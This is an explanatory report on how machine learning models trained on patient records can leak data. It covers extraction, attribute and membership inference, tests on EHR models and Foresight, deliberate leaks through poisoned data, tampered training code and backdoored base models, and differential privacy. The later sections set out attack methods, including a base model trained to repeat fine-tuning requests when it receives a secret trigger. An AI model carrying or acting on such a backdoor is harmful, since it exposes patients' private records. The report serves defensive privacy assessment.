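If each try has a small probability p of producing a passage, an attacker needs about 3 / p tries for a 95% chance of extracting it at least once, because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a passage with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tries. Thirty people could make that many with 1,000 queries each, so a hospital should limit total queries as well as each user's. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand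 a second would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

Beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial continuations, takes much less computation than 100,000 random tries. It recovered another 1.8% of the book word for word that those tries would probably have missed. It needs the probabilities of the possible next tokens, which anyone with the weights can see but a service can withhold.

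### Open weights and a limited service

In copyright law, Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, similarly distinguish memorisation, a fact about a model's weights, from extraction, a fact about its outputs. Courts have disagreed about whether a model can itself be a copy. In November 2025 a German court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract.

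That standard suits a hospital that offers its letter-writing model as a service, strictly limits queries and doesn't show probabilities. The relevant figure is the share of letters that someone could recover within the limit, the equivalent of the 12.3% for *The Da Vinci Code*. A letter that the model would generate with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is no reason to refuse an account to a doctor from another hospital.

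It is a reason to hesitate before publishing the weights. Suppose an employer has most of a worker's letter but not the diagnosis. With the weights, the employer can compute the probability of the letter with each possible diagnosis filled in. If the probability is 10⁻¹⁵ with epilepsy and 10⁻¹⁹ with migraine, the employer has learned in two calculations that the model rates epilepsy 10,000 times more likely, without the model ever producing the letter. The employer would still have to allow for how well an ordinary medical model could guess, but could easily check by running the same test on one. For open weights the relevant figure is therefore closer to the 68.5%, and that is a minimum, because the test misses some memorised text and someone may later invent a better search.

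A service that shows probabilities falls between the two, since its users can run the employer's comparison one query at a time. In each case the hospital has to work out the figures before release, and whoever does this needs access to the original letters as well as the weights.

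## Models trained on personal records: attributes, dataset statistics and patient files

An employer carries out attribute inference by comparing the probability a language model gives a letter when the diagnosis is filled in as epilepsy with the probability when it is filled in as migraine. The method also works on other kinds of models, including ones too small to store a letter. In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues used it in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* to infer a genetic marker from a model that only suggests a dose of warfarin.

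Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, too much causes bleeding, and the right dose varies a great deal between people, partly because of a gene called VKORC1. Researchers had therefore fitted a model to patients' records that predicts the dose from age, height, weight, other medicines and DNA. Fredrikson and colleagues considered an attacker who has the model, a patient's ordinary details and the dose the patient ended up taking, but not the DNA. The attacker runs the model backwards:

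1. Enter the patient's known details.
2. Run the model once for each possible version of the marker.
3. Weight each version by how close its predicted dose comes to the real one, and by how common the version is in the population.
4. Choose the version with the greatest weight.

Suppose 40% of people have no copy of some genetic variant, 45% have one and 15% have two. For this patient, the model predicts 5 mg a day with no copies, 3.5 mg with one and 2 mg with two, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 mg. If the patient takes 2 mg a day, the chance that they have two copies rises from 15% to about 66%, and the chance that they have none falls from 40% to about 0.2%.

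In the real study, the attack predicted the warfarin marker better than guessing from population frequencies, and nearly as well as a model built to predict it. An attacker could use the same steps to look for any trait that a model takes as input, including traits that may seem more private than a warfarin marker.

### Patients the model never saw

The attack would work about as well on a patient who had never been treated at the hospitals that supplied the records, because the link between the gene and the dose holds for nearly everyone who takes warfarin. Anyone who read about the link in a textbook could do a similar calculation. The main objection to the warfarin result is that it combines a fact about human biology with the patient's prescription, and the patient's own record may have contributed almost nothing. Jebreel and colleagues argue more generally that an inference threatens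 privacy only if it reveals more than the attacker could already learn from population statistics.

The patient would have been just as exposed if the hospital had deleted their file before training. Giving fewer researchers access to the data would not have protected the patient either, unless it had stopped the research altogether.

To find out how much of an inference comes from a person's own record, a researcher can run the same attack on people who were in the training data and on people who were not:

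excess = success rate on members − success rate on non-members

If the attack finds the right marker for 62% of members and 60% of non-members, training on the members' records accounts for 2 percentage points, and general medical knowledge and lucky guesses account for the other 60. As in a membership test, the non-members should be a random sample of the records, held back before training.

A model can cause harm even if it reveals no more about the people in its training data than about anyone else. An insurer could use it to work out a patient's genetic risk, whether or not the patient's record was in the training data. A hospital may therefore want to control who uses such a model, but the same reason would apply to any accurate predictor of a sensitive trait, including one trained on public data.

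### When the secret is a statistic

The comparison also misses property inference, because adding or removing one person barely changes a statistic of the whole training set.

Karan Ganju and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2018, in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks*. In one experiment, the target was a model that uses a computer's hardware activity to detect Bitcoin mining. The attacker had the model's weights and wanted to know whether the computers that supplied its training data had patches against Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws. The attacker trained many similar models, some on data from patched machines and some on data from unpatched ones. The attacker then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights, and applied it to the target.

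The attack is difficult because the units in each layer of a neural network have no fixed order. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every prediction unchanged, so two models that behave identically can look completely different to the attack's classifier. The attack worked once Ganju and colleagues represented each layer in a way that ignores the order. In another experiment, a model that recognises smiles revealed how attractive the people in its training photographs were compared with other people.

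The owner of the machines would want to keep a statistic like the one about patches from hackers. A hospital might likewise want to keep its infection rate after surgery confidential, but the weights of a model trained on its surgical patients might expose it. Sometimes a statistic also reveals something about individuals. If nearly everyone in a clinic's dataset has HIV, an attacker who learns this can infer that anyone seen in the waiting room probably has it too. The same applies to a small community whose members supplied most of a dataset. But the share of people with diabetes in a dataset covering all of England reveals little, because the government publishes a similar figure.

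A hospital worried that a model could reveal statistics about its training data has more reason to be careful with a model trained on one clinic's records than with one trained on a national sample. Ganju and colleagues' attack needs the weights, so allowing only query access would block that version.

### Models of patient histories

Much of the recent work on health records uses MIMIC-IV, a large set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Researchers turn each patient's history into a string of codes for diagnoses, medicines, test results and the time between them, and train a model to predict the next code. Such a model is called a foundation model because hospitals can adapt it to many tasks.

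Tonekaboni and colleagues tested one of them, EHRMamba2, against attackers who knew either a patient's age or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record, with any code for the sensitive condition removed. The researchers counted a condition as disclosed if the model produced it in more than 30% of its attempts. This never happened when the attacker knew only the age. The table shows the results for 10 and 50 codes.

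| Condition | Patients who have it | Found with 10 codes | Disclosures that were right | Found with 50 codes | Disclosures that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 5% | 0.4% | 35% | 1.8% | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 2.3% | 47% | 8.4% | 58% |
| Mental illness | 6% | 0.4% | 89% | 11.4% | 72% |

With 50 codes, the attack found about one in nine of the patients with a mental illness, and 72% of its disclosures were correct, compared with a 6% rate of mental illness among all patients. The table has no comparison group to show how much of this the model could have predicted from general medical knowledge, so the result may be less serious than it looks.

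The other tests were more reassuring. When the model came closest to reproducing a patient's real history, the matching parts were mostly routine blood tests with normal results. It also produced rare codes less often than they occur in the data. A membership attack on 10,000 records did not separate members from non-members by a statistically significant margin, even when the attacker had 1,024 codes for each person.

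Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, added the missing comparison group of patients held out of training. They trained their own model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, then chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with a diagnosis of depression. The attacker knew the shortest opening of each record that would single it out from the training data, and this opening never mentioned depression. The researchers generated 20 continuations of up to 1,000 codes for each patient.

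The code for depression appeared in 982 of the 6,000 continuations for the training patients, or 16.4%. For the held-out patients the figure was 16.8%, so training on a patient's record did not make the diagnosis any easier to obtain. The uncertainty range for the difference was −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points.

Stibbe and colleagues also ran the attack on similar patients who had never had the diagnosis. The model still produced it in 11.0% of continuations for patients in the training data and 12.0% for patients outside it. Since 12% of patients have depression, an attacker who sees it in one continuation should raise their estimate from 12% to only about 17% for a patient in the training data and 16% for one outside it.

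They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model had memorised nothing. A short opening contains few clues, and the diagnosis may come later in the record than the 1,000 codes the model generated. So they ran two further tests. In one, the model had to predict codes 401 to 500 of a patient's record from up to 400 earlier ones. It did better with more context for both 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, and was at most 0.7 percentage points better on the training patients.

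The other test used a second model, trained on the same patients after a random label, A or B, was added to the end of each record. No medical knowledge could help predict this label, so any success had to come from memorising the patient. The AUC was 0.549 for the training patients and 0.500 for the held-out ones. The model had therefore memorised something about the training patients as a group, but it made confident predictions for very few of them.

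To check whether the test had found little simply because it was weak, Stibbe and colleagues trained the same kind of model on only 1,000 patients until it overfitted badly. The AUC was 1.000 for those patients and 0.500 for patients the model had not seen. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation, which the large model did not show.

*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data (2026)* finds that models producing artificial hospital measurements preserve privacy.

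### Rare patients

These results are limited evidence about the risk to patients with rare diseases. Stibbe and colleagues chose depression because it is common, and an average over 300 people can hide a few who are badly exposed. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested diagnoses that occurred only once, but the results were inconclusive. They also singled out patients over 85, about 5% of MIMIC, because these patients are easier to identify and any leak would therefore harm them more.

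In *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues give the example of a man born in 1962 who lives in a particular postcode district in Swansea. An attacker who knows only his sex, year of birth, marital status and district has a 6% chance of picking him out of a de-identified dataset if he has never married, and a 93% chance if he is in a same-sex partnership. If the attacker also knows his month of birth, the chances rise to 53% and 99%.

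These figures are about identifying people in the data, not extracting the data from a model, but an attacker usually has to do both. A model that reproduced a patient's history without a name would do little harm if the history fitted thousands of people. An unusual history may be enough to identify the patient, so the same rate of leakage is more dangerous for patients who have one.

### Clinical notes, scans and genomes

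Free text poses a different problem from lists of codes because it contains names and phrases. In *Does BERT pretrained on clinical notes reveal sensitive data?* (2021), Eric Lehman and colleagues asked whether a hospital could safely publish a language model trained on its notes. They trained BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, on notes from the same Boston hospital, after putting made-up names where the real ones had been. The attacker knew a patient's name and tried to recover the patient's conditions.

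Lehman and colleagues recovered nothing useful with simple methods, but they warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. The model they tested fills in gaps in text, which makes it a harder target than one that writes whole letters. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the letter-writing model a hospital would use today.

Medical scans are the worst case so far. In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), Salman Dar and colleagues trained image generators on sets of CT, MRI and X-ray images. The generators reproduced more than a third of their training images, and about two thirds of the generated scans were copies of a real patient's. The generators needed no prompt, so an attacker could obtain a copy without knowing anything about the patients. Without the training images, though, it would be harder to tell which scans were copies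 and whose they were.

Hotchkiss and colleagues report that a brain is as distinctive as a fingerprint, so someone with a person's scan from one dataset could find the same person in another. Hospitals usually remove the face from a head scan before sharing it, but software can sometimes reconstruct the face if features such as the eyes remain.

The gap between what attackers have recovered and what people fear is widest for DNA. The October 2026 attack on Evo 2 recovered plasmids and viruses, which belong to no patient, so it has no results for people, including those with rare variants. If a model trained on patients' genomes leaked as much, the damage would last longer than with most health data, since a person can't change their genome and shares much of it with relatives. Hotchkiss and colleagues also note that an attacker can use neighbouring markers to fill in ones that a data holder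 has masked, and can estimate features such as eye colour and height from DNA.

### Bookings made through a chatbot

Customer-service bots often train on conversations with real customers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked the kind of bot that takes restaurant bookings. At each turn, the bot writes a short summary of the customer's request, with details such as the restaurant, time, party size and phone number, and uses it to search a database. The training data contains these summaries, which Zhang and colleagues tried to recover.

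The attacker can query the bot and see the probability of each next word, but has none of the original conversations. The attacker prompts the bot with the marker that introduces a summary and lets it continue. Without constraints, the bot tends to produce nonsense, so the attacker first works out which topics and fields it covers and restricts its choices to those. The attacker then ranks the results, correcting for phrases that are probable in any conversation, and keeps the top 100.

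When the attacker knew nothing else, at most 67% of the individual details in the top 100 came from the training data, and at most 26% of the complete summaries did. When the attacker already had part of a summary, the highest figures were 100% for individual details and over 70% for complete summaries. Across all experiments, the method recovered hundreds to thousands of summaries.

These are best-case figures, and the population-pattern objection applies here too. Any restaurant bot will produce "Italian" and "7 pm", and both will be in its training data whether or not it has memorised a particular booking. A complete summary with a name and phone number is much harder to explain as a guess, so the 26% and 70% figures are more informative than the higher ones.

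Repetition makes these leaks worse, as it does with other text. Each turn of a conversation repeats the summary from the turn before, so if a customer takes ten turns to book a table, the same details can appear in the training data up to ten times. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on each conversation once as a whole and having the bot copy details from the current conversation instead of generating them.

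### A thousand records or billions

The most worrying results for a hospital come from fine-tuning, because each record in a small dataset makes up a large share of the training data. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* describes fine-tuning open language models on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, about 660 pages in total.

The attacker first inferred membership by dividing the fine-tuned model's loss on a passage by the original model's loss, treating a low ratio as a sign that the passage was in the fine-tuning data. When the model had been fine-tuned for a single pass over the data, this identified about 95% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.99. Unlike LiRA, this attack doesn't require training reference models, because the attacker can often download the original model.

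For extraction, the attacker knew the first 50 tokens of a passage, had the model generate 20 versions of the next 50, and used the loss ratio to choose the best one. With Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, the chosen version was exactly right for about one passage in seven after two passes over the training data, half after three and nine in ten after four. Versions that were not exact still recovered some of the text. Across the chosen versions, 48% of tokens matched the original after two passes and 81% after three.

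SAFR AI also considers a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient records, each with the patient's name at the top. An attacker who knows only the name has perhaps two tokens to start from. With an opening that short, a chat version of Llama 2 had more than a one in ten chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens word for word for 13.6% of the passages tested. At a one in ten chance per attempt, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of success, so limiting each user to 1,000 queries would be no protection.

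Results were very different for ordinary models pretrained on billions of passages. When the researchers gave these models a 50-token opening from their training data, the probability of the right continuation was almost always too low to measure extraction. The same pattern appeared in the patient-history models, where the AUC fell from 1.000 for 1,000 patients to 0.549 for 228,508. However, Stibbe and colleagues also overfitted the small model on purpose, and they say researchers still need to vary model size, data size and training length one at a time.

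The hospital's 40,000 patients fall somewhere between these cases. The hospital could train for one pass over the letters, then test the model against held-back letters before going further. SAFR AI advises against giving outsiders access to a model fine-tuned on private data unless the developers have added protections such as differential privacy. This is step 4, and the evidence for it is much stronger for small fine-tuned models than for large pretrained ones. An approved researcher with a modest budget is probably more likely to build a small fine-tuned model.

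### Foresight

NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives the model's training data as more than 10 billion events from about 57 million people, including hospital admissions, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and vaccinations between November 2018 and December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the developers Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 13 billion events from 51 million patients. ZME Science reports that an earlier version used 1.5 million records from London and that the national version is based on Llama 2.

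The GPs' complaint that led to the pause was about permission. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2025) said doctors wanted to be sure nobody was using patients' data beyond its agreed purpose. The joint committee of GPs' organisations asked for a pause in processing and for NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

This account of what happened next comes mostly from a hostile source, medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. It reports that the regulator found NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, legally responsible for how the project used the data, so the complaint against Health Data Research UK did not proceed. It also quotes the developers' August 2026 preprint. By the time of the pause, the developers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, and had measured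 how well it predicted outcomes linked to Covid-19. They had not yet asked to take even the summary results out of the secure system.

The published accounts don't describe any tests of whether the model leaks patient data. NHS England's page lists safeguards: the data are de-identified, only approved researchers have access, and neither the data nor the model may leave its secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing but cannot see the data or the model. medConfidential mentions predictions and performance figures but no attempt to extract a record, though an attempt may have gone unreported. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, said it was hard to be completely certain that nobody could identify a person in data this rich.

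The developers might be able to compare members with non-members without training anything new, because the preprint mentions a test set. If that set consists of randomly chosen patients whose records were never used in training, they could try Stibbe and colleagues' depression test on Foresight directly. The test would not work if the set consists of later years of the training patients' histories, because those patients are members.

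The size of the dataset should give patients with rare conditions some protection, because fewer of them will be the only case. A disease that affects one person in a million would appear in about 57 histories. But NHS England also presents the study of rare diseases and minority groups as a benefit of using the whole population, and patients in these groups would find it hardest to deny that a leaked record was theirs. An average over 57 million patients would not show their risk, so the developers would have to test for it separately.

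The project was still on hold in 2026, according to medConfidential, although the government had by then issued a new direction allowing wider use of the GP data. medConfidential says the developers have not submitted Foresight for approval. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, told New Scientist that nobody yet knows how to build powerful generative models that protect patients' privacy, and that models like Foresight should stay under strict NHS control. Under the rules NHS England describes, Foresight is subject to such control, since no outsider has the weights or can query it.

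## Leaks arranged by someone with a hand in training

The leaks described so far were accidents of ordinary training. A dishonest person can make a model leak far more by writing the training code, contributing some of the data, or supplying the ready-made base model that a hospital fine-tunes on its own records.

Step 5 of the argument, giving fewer people access to the data, needs evidence about people, and these attacks come closest to providing it. But the attackers in the main experiments are suppliers and partners who never see the confidential dataset, so a hospital that halved its list of approved researchers might not remove any of them.

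### Records hidden in the weights

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a dishonest supplier of training code. The data holder runs the code on an isolated computer, checks that the resulting model is accurate, and releases it. The supplier does not see the data or the training. A TRE works in much the same way.

In the simplest version, the code trains a model normally and then alters its weights. A computer typically stores each weight as 32 binary digits, or bits, and the last of these change the value so little that the model doesn't need them. The code can overwrite them with compressed training records, which anyone who gets the weights can read back. Song and colleagues did this to a model that sorts online discussion posts into 20 topics. It had about 2.6 million weights, and using 22 bits of each made room for 57 million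 bits, enough to hold 70% of the training posts. The model was 80.6% accurate on new posts before and after the change.

By the same arithmetic, a neural network with a million weights and 20 spare bits in each could hold 500 bits on each of the hospital's 40,000 patients, enough for a couple of dozen diagnoses. A logistic regression with 50 weights could hold only 1,000 bits in total. A small, simple model can therefore hold little stolen data, which is a reason to release one instead of a larger model if it predicts nearly as well.

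The data holder can defeat this version by filling the spare bits with random noise. Other versions hide the records during training, by adding a term to the loss that pushes the weights towards a pattern. The term looks like regularisation, a standard penalty for reducing overfitting. Song and colleagues used one of these methods to store 25 photographs almost perfectly in a model that judges gender from faces, without reducing its accuracy. On the harder task of recognising individual people, the same method reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The weights of such models have an unusual distribution, but a checker would have to know what a normal one looks like.

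Offering only query access does not prevent these leaks. Song and colleagues also had the code add made-up examples to the training data, with labels that encoded the real records one bit at a time. The model memorised the labels, so the attacker could recover them by generating the same examples again and querying the model with them. In the gender model, 170,000 made-up examples stored 17 faces and reduced accuracy by half a percentage point, and the weights looked normal.

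Each query to that model yields one bit, so an attacker limited to 1,000 queries would get about a tenth of one face image. But 1,000 bits are enough to reveal the HIV status of 1,000 patients. A query limit that protects scans or letters may do little to protect a single sensitive fact.

Song and colleagues conclude that data holders should demand to see the training code and understand it, but warn that reading it may not reveal a deliberate leak, because the method resembles ordinary practice. Their work is a good argument for reviewing code and for preferring widely used libraries to a stranger's script.

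The risk of a deliberate leak is also the best argument for vetting people. An approved researcher who writes the training code can arrange one more easily than an outside supplier, because the researcher can read the records and choose which to hide in the model. Ritchie and colleagues saw this danger in letting models out of trusted research environments (TREs).

### Planted data that exposes other people's

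A partner who only contributes data has less power but can still make other people's records easier to attack. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who adds examples to the training data once and then queries the finished model.

Unusual records are the easiest to detect, so the attacker makes an ordinary record look unusual. For membership inference, the attacker adds to the training data copies of the target record with a wrong answer. These copies push the model towards the wrong answer, and the real record, if present, noticeably shifts it back towards the right one. Copies with the right answer would not help, because the model would then be confident about the record whether or not the real one was there.

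One target was a photograph of a ship. Models trained on it gave the correct label a confidence of 99.99% to 100%, and models trained without it gave 99.98% to 100%, so the attacker could not tell whether a model had been trained on it. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, the range was 0.4% to 28.5% for models trained on the original photograph and 0% to 2.4% for models trained without it. Any confidence above 2.4% then showed that the model had been trained on the original.

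The table shows their main results. The first three rows give the share of targets found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the last gives the median number of guesses needed.

| Target | Planted data | Without planting | With planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a chosen photograph | 8 mislabelled copies | 7% | 59% |
| Membership of any photograph from an honest partner | Half the training set | 9% | 16% |
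| A person's gender in census records | 16 mislabelled copies | 1%, with an older attack | 30% |
| A six-digit number in a text | 64 passages, plus control of the text before the number | 9,018 guesses | 230 guesses |

The image model's accuracy on new photographs fell from 92% to 88%, but the researchers were attacking 250 photographs at once with up to 4,000 planted copies. An attacker interested in one person would plant only a handful of copies, and the hospital would be unlikely to notice any drop in accuracy.

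Planting also removes two protections that the earlier evidence suggested. Among the 5% of photographs that were hardest to detect, planting four copies of each raised the share found from 0.1% to 43%, so a patient can't rely on having an ordinary record to avoid detection. With 16 copies, a single fixed threshold found 43% of members without any reference models, so the attacker no longer needs much computing power.

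The second row of the table covers two hospitals that pool their records. They might use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets them train a joint model without showing each other their files. This would not prevent the leak, because a dishonest hospital can follow the procedure exactly while contributing data chosen to cause it. Pooling may still reduce memorisation of rare cases, as Feldman's argument suggests, but only if the partners are honest.

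Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that caps how much any one example can add to the loss. A moderate cap weakened the attack on chosen photographs but did nothing against a partner who had supplied half the data. A much tighter cap brought ordinary membership inference close to chance, but it cut the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and planting poisoned examples still tripled the share of members found. They argue, but did not test, that differential privacy would prevent the attack because it limits the influence of every record in any dataset, including a poisoned one.

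They also made no attempt to disguise the planted data, so a hospital that looked for several files on the same patient with contradictory outcomes would probably catch this version of the attack. The attack is therefore a reason to check contributed data and to choose partner institutions carefully. It is little evidence about the risk from an analyst who can read the records but can't add to them.

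### Secrets the attacker has never seen

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't have the target's record and knows only its form, for example that the training data includes a line giving Alice's social security number. The attacker adds decoy versions of the line with random numbers and arranges for training to raise the model's loss on them, while ordinary training lowers the loss on the real number. The model ends up assigning a high probability only to the real number.

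The researchers planted 100 made-up secrets in the training data of nine language models and counted how many each model produced more than half the time when prompted. After ordinary training, the models produced 0% to 1% of the secrets this often. When the attacker could also change how the training software computed the loss, they produced 99% to 100%. When the attacker could only add data, the six smaller models produced 54% to 76%, and the three Llama models produced 98% to 100%.

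Another test used federated training, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which averages them. One dishonest participant among ten exposed 83% to 100% of the others' secrets, compared with 0% to 7% when all ten were honest. Average scores on six standard benchmarks mostly changed by two percentage points or less, though one model in the federated test lost nearly four.

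The set-up favoured the attacker because the models trained for 20 passes over the data, and in the federated test for 10 passes in each of 80 rounds. Repeated passes encourage memorisation even without an attack. The attacker needed about 100 decoys for each secret. Using 50 had little effect, and using 500 or more weakened the attack.

The researchers tested four published defences for federated training, all of which compare the updates that participants send to the server. AlignIns excluded the attacker and kept all the honest participants. Mesas excluded the attacker but also several honest participants. M-Krum and FreqFed did not stop the attack. A group of hospitals training this way would have to choose its defence carefully. The test covered only one small model and one attacker.

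### The claim about differential privacy

The abstract of *Loss Landscape Poisoning* also claims an attack that bypasses differential privacy, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the rest. Differential privacy adds noise during training, and epsilon measures the strength of the resulting guarantee. Lower values mean more protection, and an infinite epsilon means no guarantee.

With the noise switched on, the poisoned model never produced the secret number. The researchers therefore listed candidate numbers and ranked them by how sharply the model's loss rose when they changed a digit or so. The table shows where the real number ranked.

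| Epsilon | Model's loss on new text | Rank of the real number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | In the top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | In the top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | In the top 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | In the top 5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| Infinite | 0.71 | First |

The real number ranked first only when the noise was too small to guarantee any privacy. At an epsilon of 10, it scored below the average decoy, so it probably made the top 100 more because the list of candidates was short than because the attack worked. These results come from one secret in one small GPT-2 model, and the attacker controlled the training loss as well as some of the data.

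Al Mamun and colleagues have shown that a little noise, without a meaningful epsilon, doesn't protect a model. They have not shown that differential privacy fails when epsilon is meaningful. The distinction matters to a hospital when a supplier says a model was trained with "differential privacy" but gives no epsilon. But in the paper's table, the defence came with much worse model performance. A loss of 4.81 corresponds to a perplexity of about 120, compared with 2 for the model with the least noise, and the model trained at an epsilon of 10 without any attack did just as badly.

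### Base models prepared to leak

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest publisher of a language model could extract requests from the private data that others use to fine-tune it. Before release, the publisher trains the model to answer a secret instruction by repeating user requests from its training data. A developer then downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private examples, each a request and a response, and puts the result online. The fine-tuned model still responds to the secret instruction, but it now repeats the developer's requests. The publisher needs only to query the model to collect them.

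The researchers prepared four open models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights and fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples. In the best practical case, where the attacker had to guess how the requests began, they recovered 76.3% of the requests word for word. When the attacker knew the opening words and generated 200 outputs per request, they recovered 94.9%. The preparation changed the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge by no more than about a percentage point, so a developer comparing benchmark scores would see nothing wrong.

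These figures took many queries, but the attack also works with fewer. A variant that needs no opening words recovered 41% of the requests from 15,000 outputs, compared with 5% from a model without the preparation. At that rate, a user with 1,000 queries would get more than 100 requests. If the hospital had fine-tuned the model to turn clinical notes into discharge letters, each request would be a patient's notes.

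Zhang and colleagues tried several defences:

- Asking the model, in ordinary words, to repeat its training data gave the game away when the secret instruction used similar words, but not when it was a string of nonsense.
- Further fine-tuning made things worse. The average match with real requests rose from 10.5% after one pass to 62.9% after ten.
- Differential privacy cut the match from 50.9% to about 1%, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%.
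- Leaving the requests out of the loss, so that the model learned only from the responses, cut the match from 29.8% to 5.2%.

According to the abstract, no defence was satisfactory, but the last one, in an appendix, comes close. It is a setting in the training software that a hospital could adopt immediately. It would protect the clinical notes but not the letters, because the model has to learn from the letters. The experiment did not try to extract responses.

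Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with a base model's weights so that an attacker could reconstruct individual records used to fine-tune it. They warn that the loose differential-privacy guarantees many developers accept are unsafe if the base model is untrusted. Yuxin Wen and colleagues, in another 2024 paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, prepared base models that make membership inference more precise. They recommend that publishers issue checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that no longer match if the file is altered. A checksum would expose an altered copy of a well-known model, but it would not help if the original publisher had tampered with the model.

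*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) points out that developers often run custom code that comes with a model's weights, and trust this arrangement because their data stays on site. If the code is malicious, it can pick out identity numbers and passwords during fine-tuning. Cleaning the data first helps, but the paper cites a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

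### Who would have to be dishonest

These are all laboratory demonstrations, mostly on public data or invented secrets. They show who would have to be dishonest for each attack to work, and so which control would help, but not how often anyone carries out such attacks.

When a leak is arranged through a tampered base model or a malicious library, the researcher inside the TRE may be entirely honest. Approving fewer people is close to useless, because ten honest researchers who fine-tune the same bad model will leak records as surely as fifty will. Screening imported code and models protects the data whoever is approved. The hospital could keep its own store of checked code and models, or ban imported models altogether.

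Only the case of a researcher who deliberately hides records in a model really supports step 5. Approving fewer people lowers the chance that one of them is a thief, and neither an accuracy test nor a code review is sure to catch one. But the thief also has to get the model out, and the hospital controls that separately. It could let all fifty approved researchers analyse the data and allow only a few, vetted more closely, to export models trained with their own code.

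## Differential privacy and what it guarantees

An honest, vetted researcher can still export a model that has accidentally memorised patient data, and testing the model first only shows whether it resists the attacks the tester thinks to try. Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any attack, including one not yet invented, can reveal about a single record.

Suppose the hospital trains its readmission model twice, once with a certain patient's file and once without it, and adds random noise both times. If both runs are about equally likely to produce any given model, someone who sees the finished model can't tell whether the patient's file was in the data. The formal definition is

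Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible models. The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets contains the extra record. Epsilon (ε) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. When ε is 0, they must be equal, so the model can learn nothing from the data. They can differ by a factor of up to 2.7 when ε is 1, and up to about 3,000 when ε is 8.

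Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. It should be well below one divided by the number of records. If a hospital with 40,000 patients published one random patient's entire file, each patient would have only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being exposed, so a delta of 1/40,000 would permit the release.

Differential privacy's guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker already knows, and it holds even if the attacker planted some of the other training records. Nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee, so it applies whether the developer publishes the weights or only answers queries.

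### Training with noise

Most private training follows a method from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, which changes ordinary training in two places:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, a list of numbers saying how to shift each weight to change the loss on that record.
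3. Cap the gradient. If its length is greater than a limit C, shrink the whole list until its length is C.
4. Add up the capped gradients, add random noise to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
5. Use the result to shift the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and add the privacy cost of this step to a running account. Stop when the account reaches the chosen epsilon.

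Steps 3 and 4 together are

noisy gradient = (1/L) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

where L is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient for record i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C.

Suppose the hospital uses batches of about 400 patients, with C at 1 and σ at 4. One patient can shift the average by at most 1/400, or 0.0025, while the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 4/400, or 0.01. The noise therefore hides any one patient. If all 400 patients shift it in the same direction, the average can move by up to 1, a hundred times the noise, so the model can still learn that elderly patients with heart failure often come back.

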